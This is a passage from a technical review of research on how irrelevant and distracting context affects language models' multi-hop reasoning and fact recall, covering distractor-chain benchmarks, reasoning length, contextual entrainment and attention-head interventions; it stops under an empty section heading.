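The following invented prompt contains a complete distractor chain. The question is who is married to the singer who first recorded "Glass Harbour".

1. Ines Corvall made the first recording of "Glass Harbour" in 1994.
2. Ines Corvall is married to the architect Tomas Reyle.
3. Mira Dunne made the first live broadcast of "Glass Harbour" in 1994.
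4. Mira Dunne is married to the painter Oskar Lind.

A model that uses lookup ignores passage 1 and searches for a marriage. It finds two, in passages 2 and 4. Neither passage mentions the song, so the model has to guess and will be right about half the time. A model that composes needs passage 1, because it starts with the recording, finds Corvall in that passage and then finds Reyle in passage 2.

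Composition can still go wrong if the model confuses the first broadcast with the first recording. It will then go from passage 3 to Dunne and from Dunne to Lind, joining two facts correctly but starting from the wrong one. The answer "Lind" can therefore come from either strategy.

Breaking the distractor chain helps to separate lookup from following links. Suppose passage 4 names Petra Voss instead of Mira Dunne. The prompt still mentions two marriages, so lookup does no better. But a model that wrongly picks Dunne now finds no spouse for her, so it may reread passage 1. If a complete distractor chain causes more errors than a broken one, some of those errors probably come from following links.

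Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, ran this comparison on HotpotQA with models that are now old. They changed a small detail in one hop of each question and had GPT-4 write passages that answered the altered question. One original question asks how many seats there are in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a hockey team, played home games. The correct answer is 3,677, but the invented passages say the team held its playoff games at Maple Leaf Arena, which has 4,500 seats. These passages replaced some of the eight existing distractors, so the number of passages stayed the same.

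The invented passages were tested in three versions. In one, they formed complete chains. In another, they came from different chains and didn't connect. In the last, they all concerned the second hop, which gave the model more rival answers but no false bridge. The table shows how many F1 points the model lost with each version.

| Model | Complete distractor chains | Unconnected passages | Second-hop passages only |
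|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21 | 17 | 16 |
| Llama 2 70B | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24 | 25 | 16 |
| Longformer, trained on HotpotQA | 18 | 23 | 24 |

Longformer, an older kind of model, behaved as expected if it was looking up the answer. It did worst when the passages contained the most rival answers, even though those answers weren't part of complete chains. The four chat models did better when all the invented passages concerned the second hop than when they formed complete chains. This suggests that they used information about the first hop and were misled when it was false. Complete chains also lowered the scores of three of the four more than unconnected passages did, though the difference was small for two. The versions used somewhat different sets of questions, so small differences are weak evidence.

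The chat models also seemed unaffected by the distractors that Jiang and Bansal designed in 2019 to defeat keyword matching. Llama 2 70B scored 53.9 F1 without them and 54.6 with them. These distractors don't link to one another, unlike the passages in a distractor chain.

Scores fell further with more distractor chains. GPT-4, the best model in the study, lost about 7 points with two invented passages and about 14 with four (from 91.1 to 77.0). The remedies that had worked for Shi and colleagues helped little here. Llama 2 70B lost about 15 points with ordinary chain of thought, 14 with self-consistency and 20 with an instruction to ignore irrelevant information, which doesn't help a model decide which of two plausible passages is irrelevant.

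Bhuiya and colleagues checked samples of the invented passages for contradictions and gave five people 49 questions. On average, they answered 70.6% correctly, and pooling their answers raised this to 84.6%. The researchers conclude that the passages don't mislead people, but no one answered the same questions without the passages, so the researchers can't tell how much the passages hurt accuracy.

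The experiment can't show a switch to composition either. In the main tests, the prompt instructed the chat models to split the question into sub-questions and answer them in turn, whether or not it contained distractor chains, so the models were already writing out a composition without distractors.

In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) combined distractor chains with false premises, which prevents a model from recalling the answer. They started with MuSiQue questions, such as which county the racing driver Mark Dismore was born in. A model had answered this question correctly using a passage that calls Greenfield the seat of Hancock County, even though it couldn't work out from the prompt where Dismore was born.

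For CRiT-QA, the researchers kept each question and replaced every later entity in its chain with an invented one. Dismore would now come from an invented town in an invented county, and a language model rewrote the gold passages to match. They then added one distractor chain for each hop. In a two-hop question, one chain goes wrong at the first hop and the other at the second. Each false answer is of the right type, so that a model looking for a county finds several. The shares of exactly correct answers were:

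| Context | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original gold passages | 59.1% | 35.0% |
| Rewritten gold passages | 50.9% | 24.8% |
| Rewritten gold passages and distractor chains | 47.7% | 19.3% |
| No passages | 0% | 0% |

Rewriting the facts lowered both models' scores more than adding the distractor chains did. Elsewhere the paper reports 44.3% for Gemini on the full test instead of 47.7%. By that figure, the distractor chains would have lowered Gemini's score by 6.6 points instead of 3.1, still less than the 8.2-point drop from rewriting.

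Yun and colleagues attribute the loss from rewriting to the difficulty of overriding memory. Part of the loss may arise because a model can sometimes recall the answer to an original MuSiQue question, but not to a rewritten one. The rewriting could also have introduced mistakes. Unfamiliar names probably aren't the main problem, because GPT-5-mini did no worse when given the full evidence after Gu and colleagues renamed everything, including the entities in the question. CRiT-QA may be harder because it keeps the real name in the question and contradicts what the model knows about that entity.

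GPT-4o's accuracy also fell on questions with more hops, from 43.8% on two-hop questions to 36.7% on three-hop questions and 31.9% on four-hop questions. Four-hop questions also have four distractor chains, while two-hop questions have only two, so the results don't separate the effect of more hops from that of more distractors.

A distractor's form matters less than how closely it fits what the question asks. CRiT-QA's distractor chains lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by at most 7 points, while MuSiQue's ordinary distractors lowered it by 50 points in Lee and colleagues' test, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that complete chains are always the worst distractors. The prompts and scoring differed, and CRiT-QA's generated passages may be easy to reject because their relations differ clearly from those in the question. Yun and colleagues also acknowledge that passages written by a language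 model may have a recognisable style.

Systems that search for documents can build distractor chains by themselves. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tested a model on multi-hop chemistry questions, letting it search several times and use each result to plan the next search. Accuracy was 30.9% in runs where most of the retrieved text was about the wrong substance and 84.8% in the others. The researchers observed these failures rather than causing them, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. A search that follows the wrong substance may also miss the right documents, leaving the context incomplete as well as distracting.

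Lee and colleagues also found that giving models tools such as search and a calculator improved their scores on clean prompts, but with any of the three kinds of distractor, the models did worse with tools than without. They suggest that models use a mistake from one step as evidence in the next.

### Do distractors make models reason more or less?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether distractors lengthen models' chains of thought. Longer chains might be expected if distractors pushed models from recalling facts to reasoning in several steps.

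In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models Olympiad mathematics problems and GPQA science questions. The models attempted each problem alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, after an unrelated problem in the same chat, and together with a second problem in one message. They nearly always wrote less when the problem came with other text than when they had it alone. One exception was Kimi K2 Thinking, which wrote slightly more on the mathematics problems after an unrelated problem.

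The largest cut in reasoning length was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash on GPQA. After one unrelated problem, its average reasoning fell from 12,927 tokens to 3,334, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. With Shakespeare in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b cut its reasoning on the same benchmark by 66%, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. A large cut in written reasoning can therefore come with either a small or a large drop in accuracy.

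Lee and colleagues sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by similarity and found that reasoning grew longer and accuracy fell as the distractors became more similar to the questions. They interpret the extra reasoning as the model checking whether the distractors were useful.

| | Rodionov and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Mathematics, science and code | Eleven benchmarks, including multi-hop questions |
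| Added text | Shakespeare or unrelated problems | Random documents, random chats and hard negatives |
| Placement | Mostly before the problem, with Shakespeare labelled as old data | Alongside the problem |
| Comparison | Added text against none | More similar text against less similar text |
| Reasoning | Usually shorter | Longer as similarity rises |

The results are compatible because the two studies made different comparisons. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens for a problem alone, 5,000 with random text added and 7,000 with a hard negative added. Its reasoning is shorter with either addition than with none, but longer with the hard negative than with random text. Lee and colleagues also found that outputs were slightly shorter when distractors were longer, which fits the results of Rodionov and colleagues.

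A similar topic alone doesn't seem to lengthen reasoning. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs, gpt-oss-120b wrote 11,055 tokens on the Olympiad problems, compared with 11,876 after Shakespeare and 24,180 with no added text. Those lemmas weren't about the particular problem, whereas Lee and colleagues had most of their hard negatives written for the question at hand, which made them more worth examining. The similarity groups in Lee and colleagues' study also mixed different kinds of text. The hard negatives probably ended up mostly in the highest-similarity groups, so some other feature of those texts could have caused the longer reasoning.

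The effect of a distractor on output length also depends on the kind of training. Rodionov and colleagues tested several versions of Olmo 3 7B on easier mathematics problems. With Shakespeare in the prompt, the fully trained reasoning version's output fell from 3,664 tokens to 2,859, while the output of the version with ordinary instruction training rose from 925 to 1,162.

### Why the length of a trace doesn't reveal the route

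In Rodionov and colleagues' experiments, putting a long irrelevant text before a problem shortened the model's reasoning, mostly because the model did less checking after it found an answer. On school competition problems, Qwen3 32B wrote 797 tokens before its first candidate answer when given the problem alone and 698 when the irrelevant text came first, a drop of 12%. After that first answer, it wrote 2,624 tokens with the problem alone and 1,677 with the irrelevant text, a drop of 36%.

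To test whether the irrelevant text itself discouraged checking, the researchers took reasoning that was almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time without irrelevant text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the irrelevant text must have caused the difference. The model also reported higher confidence in the same unfinished reasoning when the irrelevant text was present.

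Less checking explains only part of the lost accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to check everything again. This raised Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on the Olympiad problems from 67.0% to 68.3% with the irrelevant text still in the prompt. When they also removed the irrelevant text but kept the same written reasoning, accuracy reached 71.8%, close to the 72.7% the model scored on the problems alone.

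A short trace can contain a complete composition. For the "Glass Harbour" question, a model needs to write only that Corvall made the recording and is married to Reyle. It could also join the facts internally and write only the answer. A model that uses lookup might write much more, comparing the two marriages at length and repeatedly without addressing who recorded the song. A long trace could also come from a model that followed the distractor chain, detected a problem and started again.

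The content of a trace is better evidence than its length. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) introduced GSM-DC, a controlled successor to GSM-IC that scores the steps a model writes. It represents each arithmetic problem as a graph of quantities, with links showing which quantities depend on which others. Quantities that are not on the path to the answer become distractors. Researchers can vary the number of distractors and the size of the graph separately, then compare each step with the correct path.

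Suppose a problem asks how much a shop earns from apples and also gives the price and number of its pears. A model that calculates the income from pears has left the correct reasoning path, even if it still gets the right total. If it instead follows the right steps but multiplies incorrectly, it has made an arithmetic mistake. Scoring only the final answer can't distinguish between these errors.

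Researchers could score multi-hop questions in the same way, by checking whether the model names Corvall as the recording artist in its trace before it names a spouse. This would miss cases where the model combines facts without writing down the steps, as when Gemma used the first document but couldn't name the bridge in Meng and colleagues' study. Researchers could cover those cases too by editing the bridge, here by swapping Corvall and Dunne in passages 1 and 3.

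## How does irrelevant text disturb the recall of a memorised fact?

Irrelevant text can lower a model's accuracy even on one-hop questions that it has to answer from memory. The size of this effect matters for the choice between lookup and composition, because composing an answer from memory takes two recalls, while looking up a memorised answer takes one.

### The cost of one distractor

To measure how much irrelevant text harms recall, researchers need to know what the model saw in training. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, used nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining corpus of about 97 million web documents is public. They took single-hop questions from two standard tests, Natural Questions and SQuAD, and searched the corpus for documents that contained the answers. A language model then checked whether the text around each answer actually answered the question.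 About two-thirds of the Natural Questions and 71% of the SQuAD questions passed.

A model doesn't learn every answer in its training corpus. The 1.9-billion-parameter version of nanochat answered only 22.6% of these Natural Questions correctly when given no documents. It did more than twice as well on questions whose answers appeared in over 50 corpus documents as on those whose answers appeared in five or fewer.

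The researchers then put a distractor before each question, using a 200-word extract from the top search result that didn't contain the answer. Accuracy fell from 22.6% to 19.4% on Natural Questions, a loss of about one in seven correct answers, and from 16.9% to 15.4% on SQuAD, a loss of about one in eleven. With a passage containing the answer, the model answered 49.2% of the Natural Questions correctly. Adding a distractor between the passage and the question lowered this to 44.7%, a loss of about one in eleven. On Natural Questions, the distractor therefore did proportionally more harm when the model relied on memory than when it had the passage.

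These distractors were on the question's topic, and the researchers didn't test random text as a control. The model may therefore have lost some answers because it copied a wrong answer from the extract, rather than because it failed to recall the right one.

A single sentence can disrupt recall much more. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, asked open models questions such as which country Tokyo is in. They compared accuracy without context, after a true sentence about something else ("Paris is part of France"), after a false sentence about the subject of the question ("Tokyo is part of France"), and after the model's own earlier answer.

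| Model | No context | True sentence | False sentence | Own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 57.0% | 7.6% | 29.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 74.3% | 69.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% | 80.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 67.4% | 54.4% | 38.1% | 69.0% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 81.4% | 64.6% | 82.8% |

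After the true sentence, the base models, which have had only pretraining, lost 13 to 49 points, while the instruction-tuned models lost at most 7.

The base Gemma's drop in accuracy after a sentence about Paris probably reflects more than a loss of recall. A base model continues text and may not treat a question as something to answer, and the scoring only checks whether the right answer appears in its output. The last column also suggests that recall isn't the only factor, because the instruction-tuned Gemma's accuracy fell by almost 28 points when it was shown its own earlier answer, although about four in five of those answers were correct.

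### Memory against a false statement

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested what makes a model answer from memory or from the prompt when the two disagree. They gave 31 open models, with up to 32 billion weights, prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often, though this varied between model families. Part of the trend comes from small models not knowing the facts. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name the author of any book in the test, even when the prompt contained no false statement.

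In 17 of the 31 models, the memorised answer was clearly more common for countries that people write about often. How often people write about a country made no difference for Qwen3 32B, the largest model. Training after pretraining had no consistent effect. Averaged over six kinds of fact, it made the instruction-tuned Ministral 3 models 21 points more likely to answer from memory and the Qwen3 models 13 points less likely.

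The wording of the question had the largest effect. Qwen3 14B never gave the memorised capital in the question-and-answer format above, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A researcher who tried only one of these wordings would conclude that the model either always or almost never answers from the prompt rather than from memory.

The researchers also inserted 128 tokens of prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Pythia 2.8B, this raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. When the prose came before the false statement, the share was only 41%. In many newer models, prose between the statement and the question instead lowered the share, by 28 percentage points in Qwen3 4B and by 39 in the base version of Ministral 3 3B.

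These tests measure how strongly a model favours the true answer over a false one. A shift towards the false answer could mean that the model recalls the true one less well or that it gives more weight to the prompt, and the results don't separate these explanations. The same paragraph had opposite effects in different models, so irrelevant text doesn't always weaken the influence of memory.

### From "Computers are useful" to a weaker "Berlin"

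Kukreja and colleagues, in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked inside five base models of up to 8 billion weights to find out why a sentence that offers no rival answer can still weaken recall. Three terms are needed to follow their account:

- The **residual stream** is the vector that the network keeps for each token, to which every layer adds information.
- An **attention head** is a part of a layer that moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens to a later one.
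- A **logit** is the score that the network gives each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities.

Their running example is "The capital of Germany is". The table shows how different sentences placed before it change the logit of "Berlin".

| Kind of context | Text before the query | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| States the answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
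| Same relation, another country | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Random word | "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant, short | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| False | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

Odds depend exponentially on logits, so a fall of 1.1 in the logit of "Berlin" cuts its odds against a word whose logit hasn't changed to about a third (*e*^−1.1 ≈ 0.33), and a fall of 2.3 cuts them to a tenth. In this example, the longer sentence about computers lowers the logit of "Berlin" almost as much as a false statement about Germany does.

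Irrelevant text can lower the logits of competing words as well as that of the correct answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the correct answer's logit by an average of 1.45 across many facts, but reduced the answer's lead over its strongest competitor by only 0.28. Irrelevant passages of about 100 tokens reduced the lead by 1.20. In Qwen2.5 7B, the short sentences slightly increased both the logit and the lead. Judging by the correct answer's logit alone therefore exaggerates how often a model will get the answer wrong.

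Irrelevant text leaves much of the recall process unchanged. The network's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, normally add associated information to the vector for "Germany". This signal stayed practically the same when an irrelevant sentence came first. The same layers also added associations to the vectors for irrelevant words such as "Computers", so the network processes a word in much the same way whether or not the question is about it.

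Other heads, which Kukreja and colleagues call parroting heads, then copy words from the irrelevant sentence to the last token, where the network predicts the answer. To check that these heads copy, the researchers replaced the information at one word with information from another word while keeping the heads' attention fixed. The heads' output moved towards the new word.

A third group of heads, in the middle layers, attends to words that could answer the question, and these heads also still work when the prompt contains irrelevant text. They gave 19–27% of their attention to a correct answer stated in the prompt, but only about 1% to unrelated text. Support for "Berlin" therefore falls even though the model still has the information about Germany and these heads attend little to the text about computers.

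To narrow down where this happens, the researchers ran each query with and without the irrelevant sentence. In the run with the sentence, they replaced the output of all attention heads in the middle third of the network, at the last token, with the output from the run without it. This restored 41–90% of the lost logit in four of the five models, but didn't help Qwen2.5 7B with the longer passages. In the same four models, the replacement also removed 45–87% of the benefit of stating the correct answer in the prompt, so it blocked useful evidence along with the distraction.

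### The intrusion heads

Kukreja and colleagues then searched for heads linked to the loss. They scored each head by the average of *a* × max(0, *c*₀ − *c*₁), where *a* is the share of the head's attention that goes to the irrelevant text, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are its direct contributions to the correct answer's logit without and with that text. A head scores high if it attends to the irrelevant text and supports the correct answer less when that text is present. They call the high-scoring heads intrusion heads, and most of them are in the last third of the network.

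Without irrelevant text, these heads attend mainly to the question and to the marker that opens the prompt. When the sentence about computers comes first, some of their attention moves to it, and they add support for words such as "Computers". "Berlin" loses support mainly because the heads pass on less information from the question; what they add from the sentence about computers hardly reduces that support directly.

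The researchers therefore tried to repair the damage by blocking the heads' attention from the last token to the irrelevant text. A head's attention always adds up to 100%, so the blocked share goes to the remaining words, which strengthens what the head takes from the question. If 20% of a head's attention was on the irrelevant sentence, the contribution of everything else grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25.

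In the four models where it was tested, a mask on about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. The tests used HotpotQA, a set of medical questions and two sets of arithmetic problems. For example, adding eight irrelevant paragraphs to HotpotQA's two gold documents cut Llama's accuracy from 68% to 18%, and the mask raised it to 47%. The average depends on which conditions are counted. The main result for the medical questions is a recovery of 63%, but an appendix that uses only conditions where every method was tested gives 45%, which would lower the overall average to about 52%.

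None of the four tests measures recall of a single fact. On fact recall, masking ten heads in Llama raised the correct answer's logit by only about 0.01, a tiny fraction of the drop caused by irrelevant sentences. Masking the 20 highest-scoring heads raised it by 0.15, but some of these heads also attend to useful evidence, and masking them recovered less accuracy on the four tests. The study's most impressive result is therefore about reading and calculating with distractors in the prompt, and its explanation of why recall weakens is only partly confirmed.

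The HotpotQA result isn't evidence about composition either. Min's model, which reads one paragraph at a time, could answer many HotpotQA questions, so the mask may have helped the models look up answers in the right passage.

The researchers also tried an oracle replacement, which recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy on average. For each token of the answer, they also ran the model on the clean prompt and copied the whole residual stream at the last token into the distracted run. This is called an oracle because it needs the clean prompt, which a real system wouldn't have. They copied it with only two layers left, when the model has almost finished computing its next token, so we would expect a high recovery whichever earlier layers the distraction had affected.

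Someone has to identify the irrelevant text before applying the mask. When a prompt contained a useful sentence and an irrelevant one, and the mask covered both, the correct answer became less probable in three of the five models.

### Favouring any word in the prompt

The extra support for "Computers" is an example of contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to give a higher probability to any token that has appeared in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues named the effect in *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) and found that it occurs even with random words. If "Promotion" comes before a question about the colour of a mango, the model becomes more likely to answer "Promotion". Such a word can become 10 to 100 times more likely, but its probability usually starts between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so the word often remains an unlikely answer.

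Irrelevant and random text also slightly lowered the correct answer's logit in four of the five models tested. Related text sometimes helped. For example, Llama 3.1 8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football", but switched to "Spanish" when the prompt followed a sentence about the language of Russia.

For questions about capitals, Niu and colleagues traced entrainment to 36 of Llama's 1,024 attention heads. In one test, they put a false sentence about one country's capital before a question about another country. The city named in that sentence rose from about 1,757th place to 38th among the model's candidates for the next word. With the 36 heads switched off, it rose only to about 1,290th. The correct capital ranked first throughout, so entrainment can be strong without changing the answer.

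Kukreja and colleagues found that none of their top 20 intrusion heads in Llama were among these 36. Two random sets of these sizes would share fewer than one head on average, so we would expect no overlap if the two groups were unrelated. The result is still evidence against the idea that the same heads cause both the copying and the lost support for the correct answer.

But those 36 heads came from a search on capitals alone. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, repeated the search in Llama separately for 19 kinds of fact, such as the colour of a fruit or the tool for a task, and then for a mixture of all 19. The mixed search selected 80 heads, 75 of which had also appeared in at least one of the separate searches. This suggests that different kinds of fact share a core of entrainment heads.

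Switching off these 80 heads more than restored the correct answer's lead over the distractor, and barely affected recall without a distractor. Zheng and Shi counted only cases where the distractor had clearly reduced that lead, about three-quarters of the total. The lead also grows when the distractor's logit falls, so a larger lead doesn't prove that the model recalled the fact better.

Liu and Chu measured accuracy, which is a better test. Across six models, a true but irrelevant sentence cut accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%. Switching off heads chosen separately for each kind of fact removed nearly all the entrainment, but accuracy rose only to 62.1%. This small recovery suggests that copying is only part of the problem. However, switching off those heads also lowered accuracy without any context to 70.7%, so the method itself caused some errors. A smaller set of heads, shared across kinds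 of fact, removed about half the entrainment and raised accuracy to 64.5%.

### Do larger models resist distraction better?

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT models. The largest has 13 billion weights, over 100 times as many as the smallest. A false statement raised the logit of the wrong answer by 9.7 in the smallest model but only 2.3 in the largest. In contrast, a random word raised its own logit by 0.8 in the smallest model and 2.0 in the largest. Both trends also appeared in the Pythia models.

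The random word barely changed the correct answer's logit at any model size, so although larger models were more likely to copy the word, their recall did not get much worse.

Liu and Chu found a different pattern in newer families of models with up to 72 billion weights. They measured how much more likely a model was to repeat a whole sentence after seeing it in the prompt. In larger models, this effect was weaker for true sentences and slightly stronger for false ones. Both studies include false statements, but their trends differ. The studies also used different models and measured different things, so it isn't clear how either trend would continue in much larger models.

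### Heads that favour memory or context

In 2024, Zhuoran Jin and others proposed a division between memory heads, which promote the answer stored in the weights, and context heads, which promote the one in the prompt. A study by Gaotang Li and others, which Fouilhé and colleagues describe, found that heads can switch between these roles when the conflict between the two sources changes slightly, so seeing which heads are active may not be enough to tell which source a model is using.

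Niu and colleagues object to assigning heads fixed roles because they found different entrainment heads for each kind of fact. Zheng and Shi's common core weakens that objection, but it doesn't restore a clean division between memory and context. Even that division wouldn't separate lookup from composition, because both can draw on memory.

### When an answer needs two recalls

Weaker recall could favour looking up a memorised answer over composing one from separate facts. In Liu and Chu's test, a true but irrelevant sentence lowered the instruction-tuned Llama's accuracy from 79.2% to 73.0%. If the same loss applied independently to each hop of a two-hop question, the chance of recalling both facts would fall from about 63% to 53%, a relative loss of 15%. A model that had memorised the whole answer as well as each single fact would lose only 8%. This is the reverse of what the hypothesis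 predicts, but it is only a calculation, because none of these studies put irrelevant text before two-hop questions that a model had to answer from memory.

Greenblatt's experiment came closest, and there irrelevant numbers improved latent composition. But those numbers came after the question, so the models could use them to work on the answer. They couldn't do this with a sentence about computers that comes before the question.

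Most of the models in these studies are also small, many are base models, and they had to answer immediately. A model that writes a chain of thought may recall some of the facts that irrelevant text would otherwise make it miss, as GPT-4o did in Cheng and colleagues' test when it first wrote down what it knew. But a model that recalls a fact may still fail to infer another from it.

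## Does training with distractors teach a model to compose?

Distractors in the prompt usually lower accuracy, but they could be useful in training. If they make a shortcut fail often enough, training should favour a method that still works, such as composition.

A model can get better at questions with distractors without composing any more than before. It may learn to filter out irrelevant passages, which helps with lookup as well as composition. It may also learn to recognise some feature of the distractors, as Min's one-paragraph reader probably did.

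### A small network that stopped guessing

The most direct evidence of a move to composition comes from a three-layer network that Guo and colleagues trained on strings of symbols. Each pair of symbols states a fact, so "A B" means that A leads to B. Every prompt contains five two-hop chains, such as "A B" and "B C", and ends with the first symbol of one of them. If that symbol is A, the right answer is C. The facts are in random order and the chains can interleave, but the first hop of a chain always comes before the second. The researchers generated new prompts and reshuffled the symbols at every training step, so the network couldn't memorise any answers.

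Over about the first 400 training steps, the network learned to answer with the end of a chain, but it gave all five ends about the same probability. At about 800 steps, it abruptly began to choose the right one.

The researchers worked out what each layer did before and after this change. The table applies their account to a shorter prompt with two chains, "A B, D E, E F, B C", followed by A.

| Layer | While guessing | After the change |
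|---|---|---|
| 1 | The second symbol of each pair stores the first: B stores A, E stores D, F stores E and C stores B | The same |
| 2 | B, E, F and C each collect every first symbol that came before them | The final A finds the symbol that stores A, which is B, and copies it |
| 3 | The final A adds up B, E, F and C and subtracts the first symbols they collected, which leaves C and F | The final A, now carrying B, finds the symbol that stores B, which is C |

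While guessing, the network picks out symbols that have ended a fact but never started one. B and E have done both, so they cancel out, leaving two candidates. These would be the same if the prompt ended with D instead of A, because the network doesn't use the question in the calculation. After the change, it composes the facts by finding the bridge, B, and using it to find C.

Measurements inside the network support this account. At step 400, the symbol at the end of a chain raised its own logit by 7.14 and lowered the logits of bridges earlier in the prompt by 1.55. It barely affected bridges that came later (−0.02), so the effect depended on the order of symbols in the prompt rather than on a fixed rule about particular symbols. By the end of training, the last symbol attended to the correct bridge in the second layer and to the correct end in the third.

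The descriptions of the first layer don't quite agree. In the main account, it stores the previous symbol from early in training, but an appendix reports that at step 400 each symbol still attended evenly to everything before it. The network may not need the stored copies to guess, because first and second symbols alternate in the prompt and it could tell them apart by position.

The composing method takes one hop per layer after the first, so *k* hops need *k* + 1 layers. Theorists had proposed another method, which links the end of each chain to its starting symbol before the question arrives. This method needs fewer layers for long chains, because the number grows only with the logarithm of *k*. Both methods can handle two hops in three layers, and the network learned the composing method, which works forwards from the question. Yao's networks, which composed facts from memory, also found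 one bridge after another in successive layers.

### Why the change was abrupt

To test whether the composing method could explain the sudden change, Guo and colleagues built a much simpler model with three adjustable numbers. Each sets the strength of one step in the method: *α* for storing the previous symbol, *β* for finding the bridge and *γ* for finding the end.

The model uses the function *S*(*u*, *M*) = *e*^*u* / (*e*^*u* + *M*), which gives the share of attention that goes to an item with score *u* when *M* other items score zero. If different symbols have unrelated representations, as the researchers assume, their equations reduce to the following:

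- *w*₁ = *S*(*α*, *N*) is how fully each symbol stores the one before it, where *N* is the length of the prompt.
- *w*₂ = *S*(*β* · *w*₁, 2*N*) is how fully the last symbol picks up the bridge.
- *w*₃ = *S*(*γ* · *w*₁ · *w*₂, 2*N*) is how much of its attention then goes to the right end.
- Loss = −log *S*(*ξ* · *w*₃, *V*) is the error that training reduces, where *V* is the number of symbols and *ξ* is a constant, set to 30.

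Each step depends on the ones before it. With *N* = 23, the length of the network's prompts, and *α* at zero, each symbol stores almost nothing about the previous one (*w*₁ ≈ 0.04), and raising *β* to 10 gives a *w*₂ of only 0.03. If each symbol stores the previous one perfectly, the same *β* gives a *w*₂ above 0.99. Improving one step therefore has almost no effect on the error until the others improve too, so training gets little signal at first. Once all three steps have improved a little, each makes the others more useful.

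When the researchers trained this model, its error stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then dropped suddenly, as *α*, *β* and *γ* rose together. The model did not show the full network's gradual early progress, which fits the view that this progress came from guessing.

This is good evidence about why the change was sudden, but it doesn't show that distractors caused it. The researchers built the composing method into the simple model and left out every alternative, so the model had no other method to switch from.

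### The same problem in English

Guo and colleagues then gave Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, the same kind of problem in ordinary sentences. They wrote six templates about family relations, places, languages, time zones and biology. In the biology template, they told the model that A is a species in the genus B and that the genus B belongs to the family C, then had it complete "Therefore, A is classified under the family". They replaced most real names with invented ones, but kept common first names and languages.

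With one distractor chain in the prompt, the probability of the right answer fell by half on every topic, as it would if the model picked one of the two endpoints at random. With more distractor chains, the right endpoint was about as probable as each wrong one.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 prompts, each with the needed chain and one distractor chain. They trained it for 1,000 steps with four prompts per step, or about four passes through the data. Afterwards, the model gave the right endpoint a high probability even when the prompt contained five chains.

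A model could answer many two-chain prompts correctly by ignoring the bridge and picking the first endpoint stated after the species in the question. If the facts come in random order, with each chain's first hop before its second, this shortcut would be right for two-thirds of two-chain prompts but only about 36% of five-chain prompts. A model that had learned only this shortcut would therefore have done much worse on the five-chain test.

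Better filtering can't easily explain the result either. Every chain in a prompt has the same form, and a passage that gives a genus's family is relevant only if that genus contains the species in the question. To discard the irrelevant chains, a model would have to follow the links between facts, which is most of what it must do to compose the answer.

It is harder to rule out that the model adapted to the format. The researchers don't report testing the fine-tuned model on new templates, or on distractors that share an entity with the needed chain. They also didn't examine its internals to see whether it found the bridge first, and correct answers to new questions don't show that it did. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that a small change to the training data let networks answer new kinds of two-hop question, but that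 they still tended to use a shortcut instead of reasoning step by step. Those networks relied on facts in memory, though, where a direct link between subject and answer is easier to form than among reshuffled names in a prompt.

Distractors may also affect composition differently when a model has to recall the facts from memory. When Balesni and colleagues put facts about other couples between the two facts a model had to learn from a training document, the model did worse on the two-hop question.

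Models released after Llama 2 seem to need less fine-tuning. Without any, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B did about as badly as Llama 2 with one distractor chain but better with several. Guo and colleagues suggest that these models are close to the abrupt change seen in the small network. The large models that Detkov and colleagues tested in 2026 answered every two-hop question correctly among 16 distractor chains, so they were past that change. They learned to do this during ordinary training, but nobody has shown that exposure to distractors was the cause.

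### What happens without distractors in training

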